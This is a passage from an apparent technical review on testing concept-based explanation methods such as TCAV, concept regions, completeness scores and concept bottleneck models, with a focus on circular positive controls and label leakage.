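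We can't rely on the classifier to remove the last trace of orientation. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied probes trained to leave the widest possible gap between two groups. They assumed that the concept's own features separate the groups perfectly and that the layer stores the correlated features separately. They proved that the probe still gives weight to the correlated features if those features alone could correctly sort the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the gap without improving accuracy.

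Fitted classifiers also introduce error. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) built a two-dimensional example in which the concept's true direction is at right angles to the model's weights, so the correct sensitivity is zero. They took the examples with and without the concept from a single class, which prevented the concept from standing in for the label. The difference of means gave a sensitivity of zero however they rotated the noise, but with a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, the sensitivity depended on the noise's angle.

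Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for TCAV. In their example, it handles unrelated noise well, but the coloured bars show that it can pick up more of a correlated feature than a fitted classifier does. Erogullari and colleagues used this method when they found the overlapping CAVs.

A fitted CAV can even give the label a score of 0 if the network is weak. For the clouds with $d$ = (2, 0), the best possible classifier is right about 88% of the time, while a poorly trained network with output weights (1, 3) would be right about 61% of the time. This network's sensitivity to the mean-difference CAV is 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, so the label gets a score of 1. Its sensitivity to the fitted CAV is 1 × 2.67 + 3 × (−1.33), or about −1.33, so the label gets a score of 0.

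### Small samples

With few examples, the CAV may point the wrong way by chance. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that the covariance of a mean-difference CAV is the sum of two terms, each group's covariance divided by that group's number of examples. In a linear last layer, every input has the same sensitivity, so a single CAV gives a score of either 1 or 0.

Suppose the classes overlap enough that the best classifier is right 84% of the time, and the analyst uses 30 concept examples and 30 controls. The expected sensitivity to the label is then nearly eight standard errors above zero, so a wrong sign is extremely unlikely. For umbrellas with the 60/40 split, the expected sensitivity is only 1.1 standard errors above zero, and about 13% of CAVs would give a score of 0. With 300 examples in each group, fewer than one in 1,000 would, so collecting more data makes the misleading score more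 consistent.

If umbrellas were equally common in both kinds of weather, the expected sensitivity would be zero, and adding examples wouldn't make the sign of the measured sensitivity stable. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports similar instability in networks for images, text and tables. In most settings, adding random examples made the CAVs more stable but left the variance of the TCAV scores about the same.

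### Earlier layers and very confident predictions

Below the last layer, the logit is not a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient can differ between inputs and the identity with average logits no longer holds.

Suppose an activation in an earlier layer is always 3 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. The logit peaks when the activation is 2 and falls by one for every unit away from that, in either direction:

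$$h(a) = 1.5 - |a - 2|$$

The logit is 0.5 for class 1 and −0.5 for class 0, so the network classifies every input correctly. The label's CAV points upwards, from 0 to 3. But at 3, a small step upwards lowers the logit, so every input in class 1 has negative sensitivity and the TCAV score for the label is 0. This happens because the gradient describes only very small steps, and the classes are far apart. The label can therefore score 0 even when the network is accurate and the CAV is correct. The linear argument didn't guarantee the strictly positive result for kidney injury in the hospital study, because that network was not linear.

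Measuring sensitivity on the probability rather than the logit, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) do in *Concept Activation Regions*, is a problem for very confident predictions because it shrinks the sensitivity almost to zero. A two-class network typically converts its logit to a probability $p$ with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens as $p$ nears 0 or 1. The sensitivity of the probability is the sensitivity of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999.

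Multiplying by a small positive number doesn't change the sign, so in exact arithmetic the TCAV score stays the same. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. The computed gradient is then typically zero, which TCAV counts as "not positive", so the network's most confident predictions lower the label's score. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using logits. A score based on the size of probability changes would be distorted at much lower logits, since it would give little weight to any confident prediction.

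### Classes are separable, but other concepts may not be

A CAV is most useful when a flat boundary can separate examples with the concept from examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that training a classifier encourages this separation for its classes but not for other concepts. The last layer of a standard classifier puts a flat boundary between any two classes, so a network that classifies well must produce activations that flat boundaries can separate by class. Classifying well doesn't require the same separation between, for example, striped animals and plain ones.

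Their example has four classes: tiger, lion, cow and zebra. Suppose that the last layer has two activations and places the classes at the corners of a square:

| Class | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each class is easy to separate from the rest. But the striped animals occupy opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the plain animals. Striped and plain animals both have an average activation of (0, 0), so a mean-difference CAV for stripes would be only sampling noise. Earlier layers might still have relied heavily on stripes to tell a tiger from a lion.

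Even for the label, the guarantee covers only pairs of classes. Suppose a network sorts parcels into small, medium and large using a single last-layer activation, which averages −1, 0 and 1 for the three sizes. A cut-off can separate any two sizes, but no single cut-off separates medium parcels from the other two sizes. If the controls are half small and half large, their average is 0, the same as for medium parcels, and the "medium" CAV is again only noise.

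Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV with a region of activation space, which can have curved boundaries or several separate parts. This allows tigers and zebras to both count as striped even though their activations are far apart. The class-level score is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region. Because the score doesn't involve the gradient or any later layer, it is high whenever the region contains most of the class, whether or not the network's output depends on the concept.

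## What does a pass or a failure tell us about the method?

A circular check is a positive control, and we learn more when the method fails it than when it passes. Suppose an analyst tests the concept "rain" on a network that reliably recognises rain in street photographs. If the method shows no effect, something has gone wrong, because the network must respond to rain somehow. If it shows a large effect, the analyst has learned only that nothing is obviously wrong. Goyal and colleagues point out this asymmetry for their own check on generated images, and it applies to circular concepts generally.

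### Reading a failure

The likely causes of a failure are problems with the pipeline, the concept examples or the model. The code might swap the concept and control groups, which turns every positive sensitivity negative. The examples might be too few or unrepresentative. Or the model might have learned so little that it barely responds to the label.

A weak model is the easiest of these to rule out, because researchers can measure its accuracy and set aside the inputs it gets wrong. In tests on synthetic time series, Mincu and colleagues built CAVs only from series on which the network was right at least 80% of the time. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, scored explanation methods only on images that the network classified correctly, so that the network's mistakes didn't count against the method.

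Poor concept examples are harder to spot. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, each from a different photograph collection. Both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Good accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that other examples would give a similar CAV, so it is worth trying another set before blaming the method for a failure.

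A method can also fail a test because the model's output has little room to change, as when an analyst measures sensitivity on a probability that is already close to 1. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a similar problem in a language model. The model already refused the test requests 83 to 100% of the time, and copying activations from one version of a request into another changed its tendency to refuse erratically, sometimes up and sometimes down. This made the method look broken, but the same copying shifted the model's moral judgements consistently, so the problem was the choice of output.

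When a method fails a positive control, we also can't interpret its other negative results until someone finds the cause. Reblitz-Richardson gives an example from another language model. The test measured how far a direction in the activations lies within a "moral" subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. Directions taken from moral content should have scored high, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, which is within the range of random directions (the top 5% of those scored above 0.557). A low score for "refusal" at that point in the network would therefore not have shown that refusal was unrelated to morality.

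### What a pass changes

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a pass should change our minds. Consider three hypotheses about an explanation method:

- it tracks use, so it reports an effect only for concepts that the model uses;
- it recovers the label, so it reports an effect for any concept that goes with the label;
- it is broken.

Suppose a method has a 0.4 probability of tracking use, a 0.4 probability of recovering the label, and a 0.2 probability of being broken. It passes the circular check with probability 0.98 if it tracks use, 0.97 if it recovers the label, and 0.10 if it is broken. These numbers are all invented, but any plausible values would give the first two kinds of method almost the same chance of passing.

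To update after a pass, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of passing. This gives 0.392, 0.388 and 0.020, which add up to 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 gives the new probabilities:

| | Tracks use | Recovers the label | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After a pass | 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.025 |
| After a failure | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

A method that fails the test is very likely broken. A pass nearly rules that out, but it leaves the other two hypotheses almost equally likely.

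A pass multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by the ratio of their chances of passing, called the likelihood ratio. If we compare the hypothesis that the method tracks use with the hypothesis that it is broken, the ratio is 0.98/0.10, or 9.8. If we compare it with the hypothesis that the method recovers the label, the ratio is 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain in *Phantom Evidence* that a convincing result is not evidence for a claim if the result is just as likely when the claim is false.

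A second test uses a concept that correlates with the label but that the model ignores. For the rain network, this might be "umbrella", if we have edited photographs and found that adding or removing umbrellas doesn't change its output. The method passes if it gives umbrellas a low score. Suppose the chances of passing are 0.9 for a method that tracks what the model uses, 0.1 for one that recovers the label and 0.5 for a broken one. If a method passes both tests, the probabilities that it is each of these types are about 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. If it passes the circular check but fails the umbrella test, the probability that it recovers the label rises to about 0.88.

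With these numbers, about 214 independent passes on circular concepts would favour tracking use over label recovery as strongly as one pass on umbrellas. In practice, even 214 might not be enough, because the passes wouldn't be independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that successes that share the same shortcut are correlated, so the evidence from them levels off. A method that recovers the label for kidney injury will probably do the same for heart failure.

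### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard for evidence. She says data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. She calls a test that meets the second condition severe.

Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. The circular check is a fairly severe test of the claim that the pipeline isn't broken, because a broken pipeline would fail it 90% of the time in the example above. A pass is therefore good evidence for that claim. But a pass is almost no evidence that the method tracks use, because a method that recovers the label instead would fail only 3% of the time.

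*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example of a test that isn't severe. Physicists often simplify a complicated system by tracking only a few quantities, and one requirement is that the current values of those quantities predict their future values. Replacing every state of the system with zero meets this requirement perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. This simplification passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the five failures were numerical accidents. It failed on all 129 when a further test checked whether it preserved chosen measurements of the original system.

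Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival when there are others. In one of her examples, a white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by comparison, but it does little to rule out 30% or 60%. We would make the same mistake if we left label recovery out of the Bayes example. With only "tracks use" and "broken" as options, and their relative odds unchanged, a pass would raise the probability of tracking use from 0.67 to 0.95. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that findings about a network need testing against explicit alternative hypotheses about what it computes.

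Our three hypotheses aren't exhaustive. A method might report any concept that is readable from the activations, whether or not the concept correlates with the label. Such a method would also pass the circular check, because the label is usually easy to read from the activations.

Mayo's other complaint concerns searching for a good result. She objects to tests based on likelihood ratios partly because they can ignore how many analyses someone tried before finding the one they report. This matters for the circular check because an analyst can adjust the layer, the examples or the time window until the method passes. Suppose a broken pipeline has a 10% chance of passing at each setting, and the analyst tries 20 settings. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

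$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The pass then lowers the probability that the method is broken from 0.20 to only about 0.18. We can account for the search with Bayes' rule, but only if the analyst reports the number of attempts.

### Four kinds of test concept

Whether a test can separate concept use from label recovery depends on two facts about the concept: whether it goes with the label, and whether the model uses it. For the rain network, the four combinations are:

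| | The model uses the concept | The model ignores the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes with the label** | "Rain" itself (circular). Both kinds of method report an effect. | Umbrellas. Only label recovery reports an effect. |
| **Doesn't go with the label** | Darkness. Only a method that tracks use reports an effect. | A random concept. Neither kind of method reports an effect. |

A network wouldn't normally learn to use a concept unrelated to its label, such as darkness. But suppose most of the rainy photographs in its training data were taken at dusk, so it learned to treat darkness as a sign of rain. The analyst then applies the explanation method to photographs in which darkness is equally common in both kinds of weather, and so is unrelated to the label. Darkening one of these photographs still raises the rain logit.

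Methods that detect concept use and methods that recover the label give the same answer for a circular concept and for a random one, so label recovery would pass both of Goyal and colleagues' diagnostic tests. Only concepts like umbrellas and darkness can distinguish the two kinds of method, and these are harder to find because someone has to establish separately whether the model uses them.

Another experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows that rejecting random concepts can be weak evidence for a method. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The researchers linked each feature to the next word, or piece of a word, whose frequency rose most relative to its usual level when the feature was active. They accepted the link if that word was more than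 four times as common as usual. This test correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features they tried, such as random directions.

They then removed accepted features from a language model's activations, one at a time, to see whether its predictions of the linked word got worse by more than its other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the accepted features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active. The association was therefore a useful clue, but more than half of the accepted features had no confirmed effect specific to their word. Some of those may have had an effect that the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect.

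### In defence of an easy test

The best argument for the circular check is that it takes very little work. The labels already exist, so nobody has to collect concept examples or edit images, and the check can expose a bug before anyone spends months on harder concepts. Yang and Kim defend their own tests on similar grounds, as a "pre-check" to run before expensive studies with people.

The check also makes up for a weakness of tests that a method passes by giving a low score. Yang and Kim note that a meaningless method that rates everything as unimportant would seem to do well on such a test. In the Bayes example, passing the umbrella test alone would leave the probability that the method is broken unchanged at 0.20. Passing the circular check as well would lower it to 0.02.

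A method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, since a bug that hides the effect of the label will probably hide weaker effects too. But very confident predictions can also hide the label's effect. A subtler concept might matter most on borderline inputs, where the probabilities can still move, so it makes sense to re-examine the method before abandoning it.

### Does an easy concept speak for harder ones?

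A pass is less useful as a guide to other concepts, because the label may be much easier for a network to learn than the concepts an analyst cares about. People often assume that the concepts are easier to learn. If "bed" helps to explain why a network classified a room as a bedroom, they imagine that the network first learned to recognise beds and then used them to recognise bedrooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing how well classifiers learn concepts and classes. They used average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks images that have a property above images that don't, and adjusted it to make rare and common properties comparable. The median score was 7.6% for a widely used collection of concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use those concepts to explain. The gap was larger for bird photographs, with scores of 2.3% for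 concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species.

The gap remained when the team looked at the concepts that mattered most in actual explanations. They picked ten scene classes at random and used an existing method to find the five most important concepts for each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", all five were harder:

| | Adjusted average precision |
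|---|---|
| Bathroom (the class) | 43.3% |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

The scene scores and concept scores aren't fully comparable, because the scene scores come from a network trained on scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers that use the features of a network trained on other photographs. But the team also tried features from a scene network and found no significant difference.

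Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, though this doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The requirement may be too strict, because a network could rely on toilets when they are large and obvious but miss so many small ones that it scores badly at detecting toilets overall.

Their results matter for circular checks even if that objection is right. A "bathroom" concept built from the class's own images should be about as easy to learn as the class. A pass shows that the method can detect an effect when the concept is easy to learn, but it is little evidence that the method works for "screen door". If the method gives screen doors a low score, the network may ignore them, or the CAV may represent them badly. Reblitz-Richardson recommends calibrating a method against a ladder of positive controls. Including some harder concepts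 that the model is known to use would show where the method stops working.

### Circular concepts and circular analysis

In neuroscience, "circular" usually refers to a different problem. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. Their main concern is "double dipping", using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to test it.

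They demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and made one of two judgements about them. They used all the scans to select the points in a brain region that responded differently between conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. It appeared to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

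The split into halves came too late, because the team had already used the test scans to select the points. When the team selected the points without the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis that also used its test data for selection, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

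Testing on independent data is the usual way to avoid double dipping, but it doesn't stop a concept from being circular. Mincu and colleagues built their kidney-injury CAV from one group of patients and measured its effect on another, so they weren't double dipping. The concept was still circular, because creatinine defined both the concept and the label in the new patients too. Double dipping finds a pattern in the noise of one dataset that disappears in the next, whereas the link between a circular concept and its label is real and will appear in every dataset that uses the same definitions.

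An analyst can make both mistakes at once, for example by choosing the layer that gives "kidney injury" the highest score and then reporting the score from the same patients. Scoring the concept on new patients would correct the exaggeration, but the concept would still be circular because it is defined by the outcome label.

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a kind of circularity closer to that of a circular concept, in which researchers inadvertently present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. He proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether a proposed discovery adds anything to it. For a concept-based explanation, the equivalent would be to test whether the concept's score contains any information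 that we couldn't have predicted from its association with the label.

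## Can a method pass and still report only what goes with the label?

It can, and TCAV is the best-documented case. Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could measure a concept's true effect on a network, and TCAV gave high scores to a concept that had no effect. They measured the effect with the causal concept effect (CaCE), which they also used in their tests on coloured digits. They also included a non-causal baseline, which is the network's average output on existing images that have the concept minus its average output on those that don't. Images with the concept may also differ in class from those without it, and the baseline counts that difference as an effect of the concept.

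### Repainting the bars

Each image in the simplest dataset shows one bar. The bar's orientation is the class, and its colour, red or green, is the concept. The team drew the images, so they could redraw any test image with the bar in the other colour but the same position and width. The true effect of colour is the average difference between the network's outputs for the two versions, which can be at most 1. The team trained a new network for each colour split.

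| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect (CaCE) | Baseline | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | Not reported | 1.0 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

We can predict the baseline's 0.21 almost exactly without a network. If half the bars are horizontal, then at the 60/40 split, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A network that is always right and ignores colour would therefore get a baseline score of 0.20.

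TCAV's 0.76 can't be compared directly with a CaCE value, because a TCAV score is a share of images and a CaCE value is a change in predicted probability. If the sensitivities to an ignored concept had random signs, its TCAV score would be about 0.5, so 0.76 is not an error of 0.76. A concept that slightly raises the logit on every image should score 1.00, so a score of 1.00 is not wrong merely because the true effect is 0.58.

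The comparison still counts against TCAV, because no change of scale can make the two columns agree. The TCAV score was higher at the 90/10 split (1.0) than at the 98/2 split (0.96), but the true effect was zero at 90/10 and 0.47 at 98/2. Any conversion in which higher scores mean larger effects would therefore put the two splits in the wrong order. Between the 50/50 and 90/10 splits, the TCAV score rose from 0 to 1.0 as colour became a better guide to orientation, while the true effect stayed at zero.

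Goyal and colleagues trained one network per split and gave no error bars, so the gap between 0.96 and 1.0 may be noise. But even if those scores were equal, TCAV would have failed to distinguish a colour that the network does not use from one that changes its predicted probability by almost half.

### Pasted objects and blonde hair

The team repeated the comparison on photographs. They pasted one cut-out object, always at the same size and place, onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, and trained networks to tell the two scenes apart. They picked these scenes because they are easy to confuse, and networks trained on more distinct scenes learned to ignore the object.

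When the object appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its true effect was 0.13 and its TCAV score was 0.723. At 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.694 and the TCAV score was 1.000.

Across the four splits in this experiment, TCAV ranked the effects in the right order. The object's association with the label rises in the same order, so label recovery would have produced the same ranking, and the result can't show whether TCAV tracks use. The bars are more informative because their association with the label changed while their effect stayed at zero.

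For their last dataset, the team trained networks to classify celebrities in photographs as men or women, with "blonde hair" as the concept. They couldn't redraw the photographed faces exactly, so they got the reference value using StarGAN, a generative model that can change hair colour. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blonde, the reference effect was 0.049 and the TCAV score was 0.755.

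The 0.049 is itself an estimate. If StarGAN also softens the face when it lightens the hair, the figure includes the effect of a softer face. If it lightens the hair only partly, the figure is too low. The team's own generative model, a variational autoencoder, gave 0.050 or 0.057 depending on how they used it. The similar results are reassuring, though both models could have the same error.

The bars show that an imperfect intervention can miss an effect almost completely. At the 99/50 split, where the true effect was 0.39, the team's estimate was 0.44 when they generated both images of each pair, but 0.04 when they started from real images and generated only the altered versions.

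### A yardstick that measures association

Crabbé and van der Schaar judged TCAV against a different standard. They compared it with their own region-based score, TCAR, on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. For every pair of a class and a concept, they worked out the share of the class's test examples that have the concept according to human annotations. They then measured how closely each method's scores correlated with those shares:

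| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region, and it is calculated without using the output layer. If someone replaced the digit network's output layer with one that outputs "3" for every picture, every TCAR score would stay the same, even though no concept could affect the output any more. The TCAV scores would all drop to 0 because the gradients would be zero.

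If the region picks out the concept perfectly, TCAR equals the share of the class that has the concept, and the correlation is 1. The annotations would give the same correlation without any network. A method that correctly gave a low score to a common concept the network doesn't use would do worse. The correlation therefore measures how well a method recovers associations in the data. TCAV's correlations are well below 1, so by this measure it does not purely recover labels.

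This is close to what Crabbé and van der Schaar set out to measure, which was whether their concept classifiers produce a "meaningful global association between classes and concepts". They conclude that TCAR reflects the true association better. Because they had chosen concepts with an unambiguous link to the classes, they thought it reasonable to expect the networks to rely on those concepts. Their broader aim was to detect concepts that a layer encodes without a flat boundary, and TCAR is well suited to that.

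Calling a concept "important" for an example is misleading here. It means only that the example's activations lie among those of the concept's examples, but a reader who takes the word in its usual sense will conclude that the prediction depends on the concept.

They also criticize TCAV for linking American crows with yellow wings. Crows plainly don't have yellow wings, but it is harder to judge whether the network links the two, because the experiment didn't change the colour of a crow's wings to see what happened to the output.

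The annotations make a high correlation easier to reach. For the digits, the appendix assigns the concepts "loop", "vertical line", "horizontal line" and "curvature" to whole classes rather than individual pictures, so the true share in each class is always 0 or 1. Every 8 is labeled as having a loop, even if the writer left it open, and all 2s get the same label, although only some people write a 2 with a loop at the bottom. A layer that separates the ten digits well is therefore enough for a correlation near 1, whether or not the network represents loops as such.

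The other datasets have a similar problem. The bird attributes were prepared using the procedure from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which gives every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. The heartbeat concepts are kinds of abnormal heartbeat, and the network's only classes are "normal" and "abnormal". With four concepts and two classes, that correlation is also computed from only eight concept-class pairs.

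One of their robustness tests shows that TCAR is only loosely tied to the network's output. They made small changes to the digit pictures, chosen to shift the network's predictions as far as possible. When they altered every test picture, TCAR's correlation with the true shares fell only from 0.99 to 0.90. They count this in TCAR's favour, which is fair if TCAR describes how a layer arranges its inputs. But it would be odd for an explanation of the predictions to change so little, since the alterations were designed to disrupt those predictions.

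They then applied TCAR to a network that predicts death from prostate cancer, trained on the records of 171,942 men. The concepts were the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely a cancer is to spread. The network did not receive the grade, but it received the two Gleason scores from which doctors calculate it. TCAR linked higher grades with death, and the authors conclude that the network identifies the grades consistently with medical knowledge. But men with high grades die more often, so TCAR would show the same pattern for any layer from which the grade can be read, including one that only passes the Gleason scores along.

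### Completeness

A concept can also score well because it is enough to reproduce the prediction. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced a completeness score for sets of concepts in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that TCAV can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a hall light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it, so the completeness score is 0 for one switch and 1 for both.

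To compute the score, an analyst measures how closely each input's activations line up with each concept vector and discards everything else about the activations. A small trained network turns these concept scores back into a full set of activations, and the rest of the original network turns those into a prediction. The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concept scores} - \text{chance accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{chance accuracy}}$$

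For example, if accuracy is 50% by chance, 90% with the original network and 80% with the concept scores alone, completeness is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Suppose the only concept is "rain", and its score is high exactly when the network predicts rain. The small network only has to turn a high score into typical rainy activations and a low score into typical dry ones. This reproduces every prediction, so completeness is 1, even though the resulting explanation is that the network predicts rain because of rain.

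*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that makes the reason clear. Let the concept $c$ and the prediction $h$ each be +1 or −1. The best accuracy with which the concept alone can reproduce the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = 1, -1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h \mid c = \ell]\big| \cdot P(c = \ell)$$

If the concept always equals the prediction, both averages have size 1 and the formula gives 1. The formula's terms describe only how often the concept and the prediction occur together, not what would happen if the concept changed.

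Suppose a network always predicts rain correctly but ignores umbrellas, half the photographs are rainy, and umbrellas appear in 90% of the rainy photographs and 10% of the dry ones. The average prediction is then 0.8 with an umbrella and −0.8 without one, so the formula gives 0.9. If the umbrella can be read perfectly from the activations, its completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

Yeh and colleagues also divide a set's completeness among its concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A concept's share is the average amount it adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set. With "rain" and "umbrella" in the set, "rain" adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its share is 0.6. "Umbrella" adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it gets 0.4, or 40% of the credit, even though the predictions don't depend on it.

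Yeh and colleagues designed completeness to measure sufficiency, and none of this makes it wrong for that purpose. They note that, with the model taken out of the formula, the score measures how well the concepts explain a dataset. But a set of concepts can be sufficient to predict an output without having produced it.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Yeh and colleagues use completeness to discover concepts as well as to grade them. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and the small network together until the concept scores predict the label well. It may do this most easily by finding directions for the classes themselves. Another term in the objective discourages this by favouring concepts whose closest image patches resemble each other.

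In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme version of this problem in explanations made of pixels. They studied methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole picture and chooses a few pixels, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone. If the predictor is usually right, the chosen pixels appear to contain the evidence.

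With a method called L2X, the predictor identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel of a digit can't contain that much evidence. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. For example, it might choose one corner for every 0 and another for every 1. The predictor learned this code during training.

Jethani and colleagues proved that such training encourages this. The best solution selects at most one feature per input when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalizes each extra feature.

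To detect the code, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels. It learns what the pixels' values indicate about the digit, but it can't learn a code because the random choices don't depend on the digit. On the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. They also built a method, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections in the same way. REAL-X's own accuracy was 93.8%, slightly lower than L2X's, but EVAL-X's accuracy on the pixels REAL-X selected was 86.7%.

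The results on chest X-rays were similar. L2X's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart was 75.0%, but EVAL-X's accuracy from the same selections was only 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations on 50 X-rays, and L2X had the worst average rank.

A common alternative is to train a new predictor on the selected pixels. This avoids giving a network masked pictures unlike any it was trained on, but the new predictor can also learn the code, in which case the explanation would pass this test for the same bad reason.

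Explanations of this kind can also leave out a feature that every prediction depends on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, a heart scan might best predict the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray when it is normal. The selector can use troponin to choose which result to pass on without ever selecting troponin itself. In simulated data with this structure, L2X selected the deciding feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always selected it.

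### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts a score for each concept, and another part, called the head, predicts the label from those scores alone. We therefore don't need an explanation method to find out whether the head depends on the concept scores. But the scores may not mean what their names suggest.

Training a model to predict the label can push extra information into its concept scores, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage happens most easily in a "soft" model, which passes each score as a number to the head, the part that predicts the label. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "young", but the difference between them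 can encode other information. A "hard" model passes on only yes or no.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, start from the share of the uncertainty about the label that disappears once we know a concept. They work out this share twice, once with the model's predicted score for the concept and once with its true value:

$$\text{leakage} = \max(0,\ s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{true}})$$ If knowing whether someone is young removes 5% of the uncertainty about the label, but the model's "young" score removes 30%, the leakage is 0.25.

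Accuracy measurements may not reveal the problem at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with less weight on learning the concepts. Both models predicted the concepts and the labels with 100% accuracy, to the precision reported. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept score with the true value, which should not lower label accuracy if the head relies on the concepts. One model was as accurate as a head trained on the true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short.

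Recent benchmarks show leakage in widely used designs. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a dataset with 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, all object parts, which are too few to identify the class. A model trained directly on the true concepts predicted the class correctly only about 12% of the time. The hard models were right 9 to 10% of the time, and the soft models 71 to 75%. The soft models' concept predictions were 98 to 99% accurate, so the usual figures would not have raised suspicion. Most of their class accuracy must have come from information in the concept scores beyond which parts were present.

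A low leakage score is not always a good sign. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had average leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The energy-based model scored lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information about the label.

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) used a more direct test, training models on meaningless concepts to see whether they still worked. One was a "label-free" bottleneck, which needs no human annotations. A language model proposes its concepts, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well each concept fits each image. Park shuffled those scores among the training images, so a picture of a bus might get the concept scores of a picture of a tulip.

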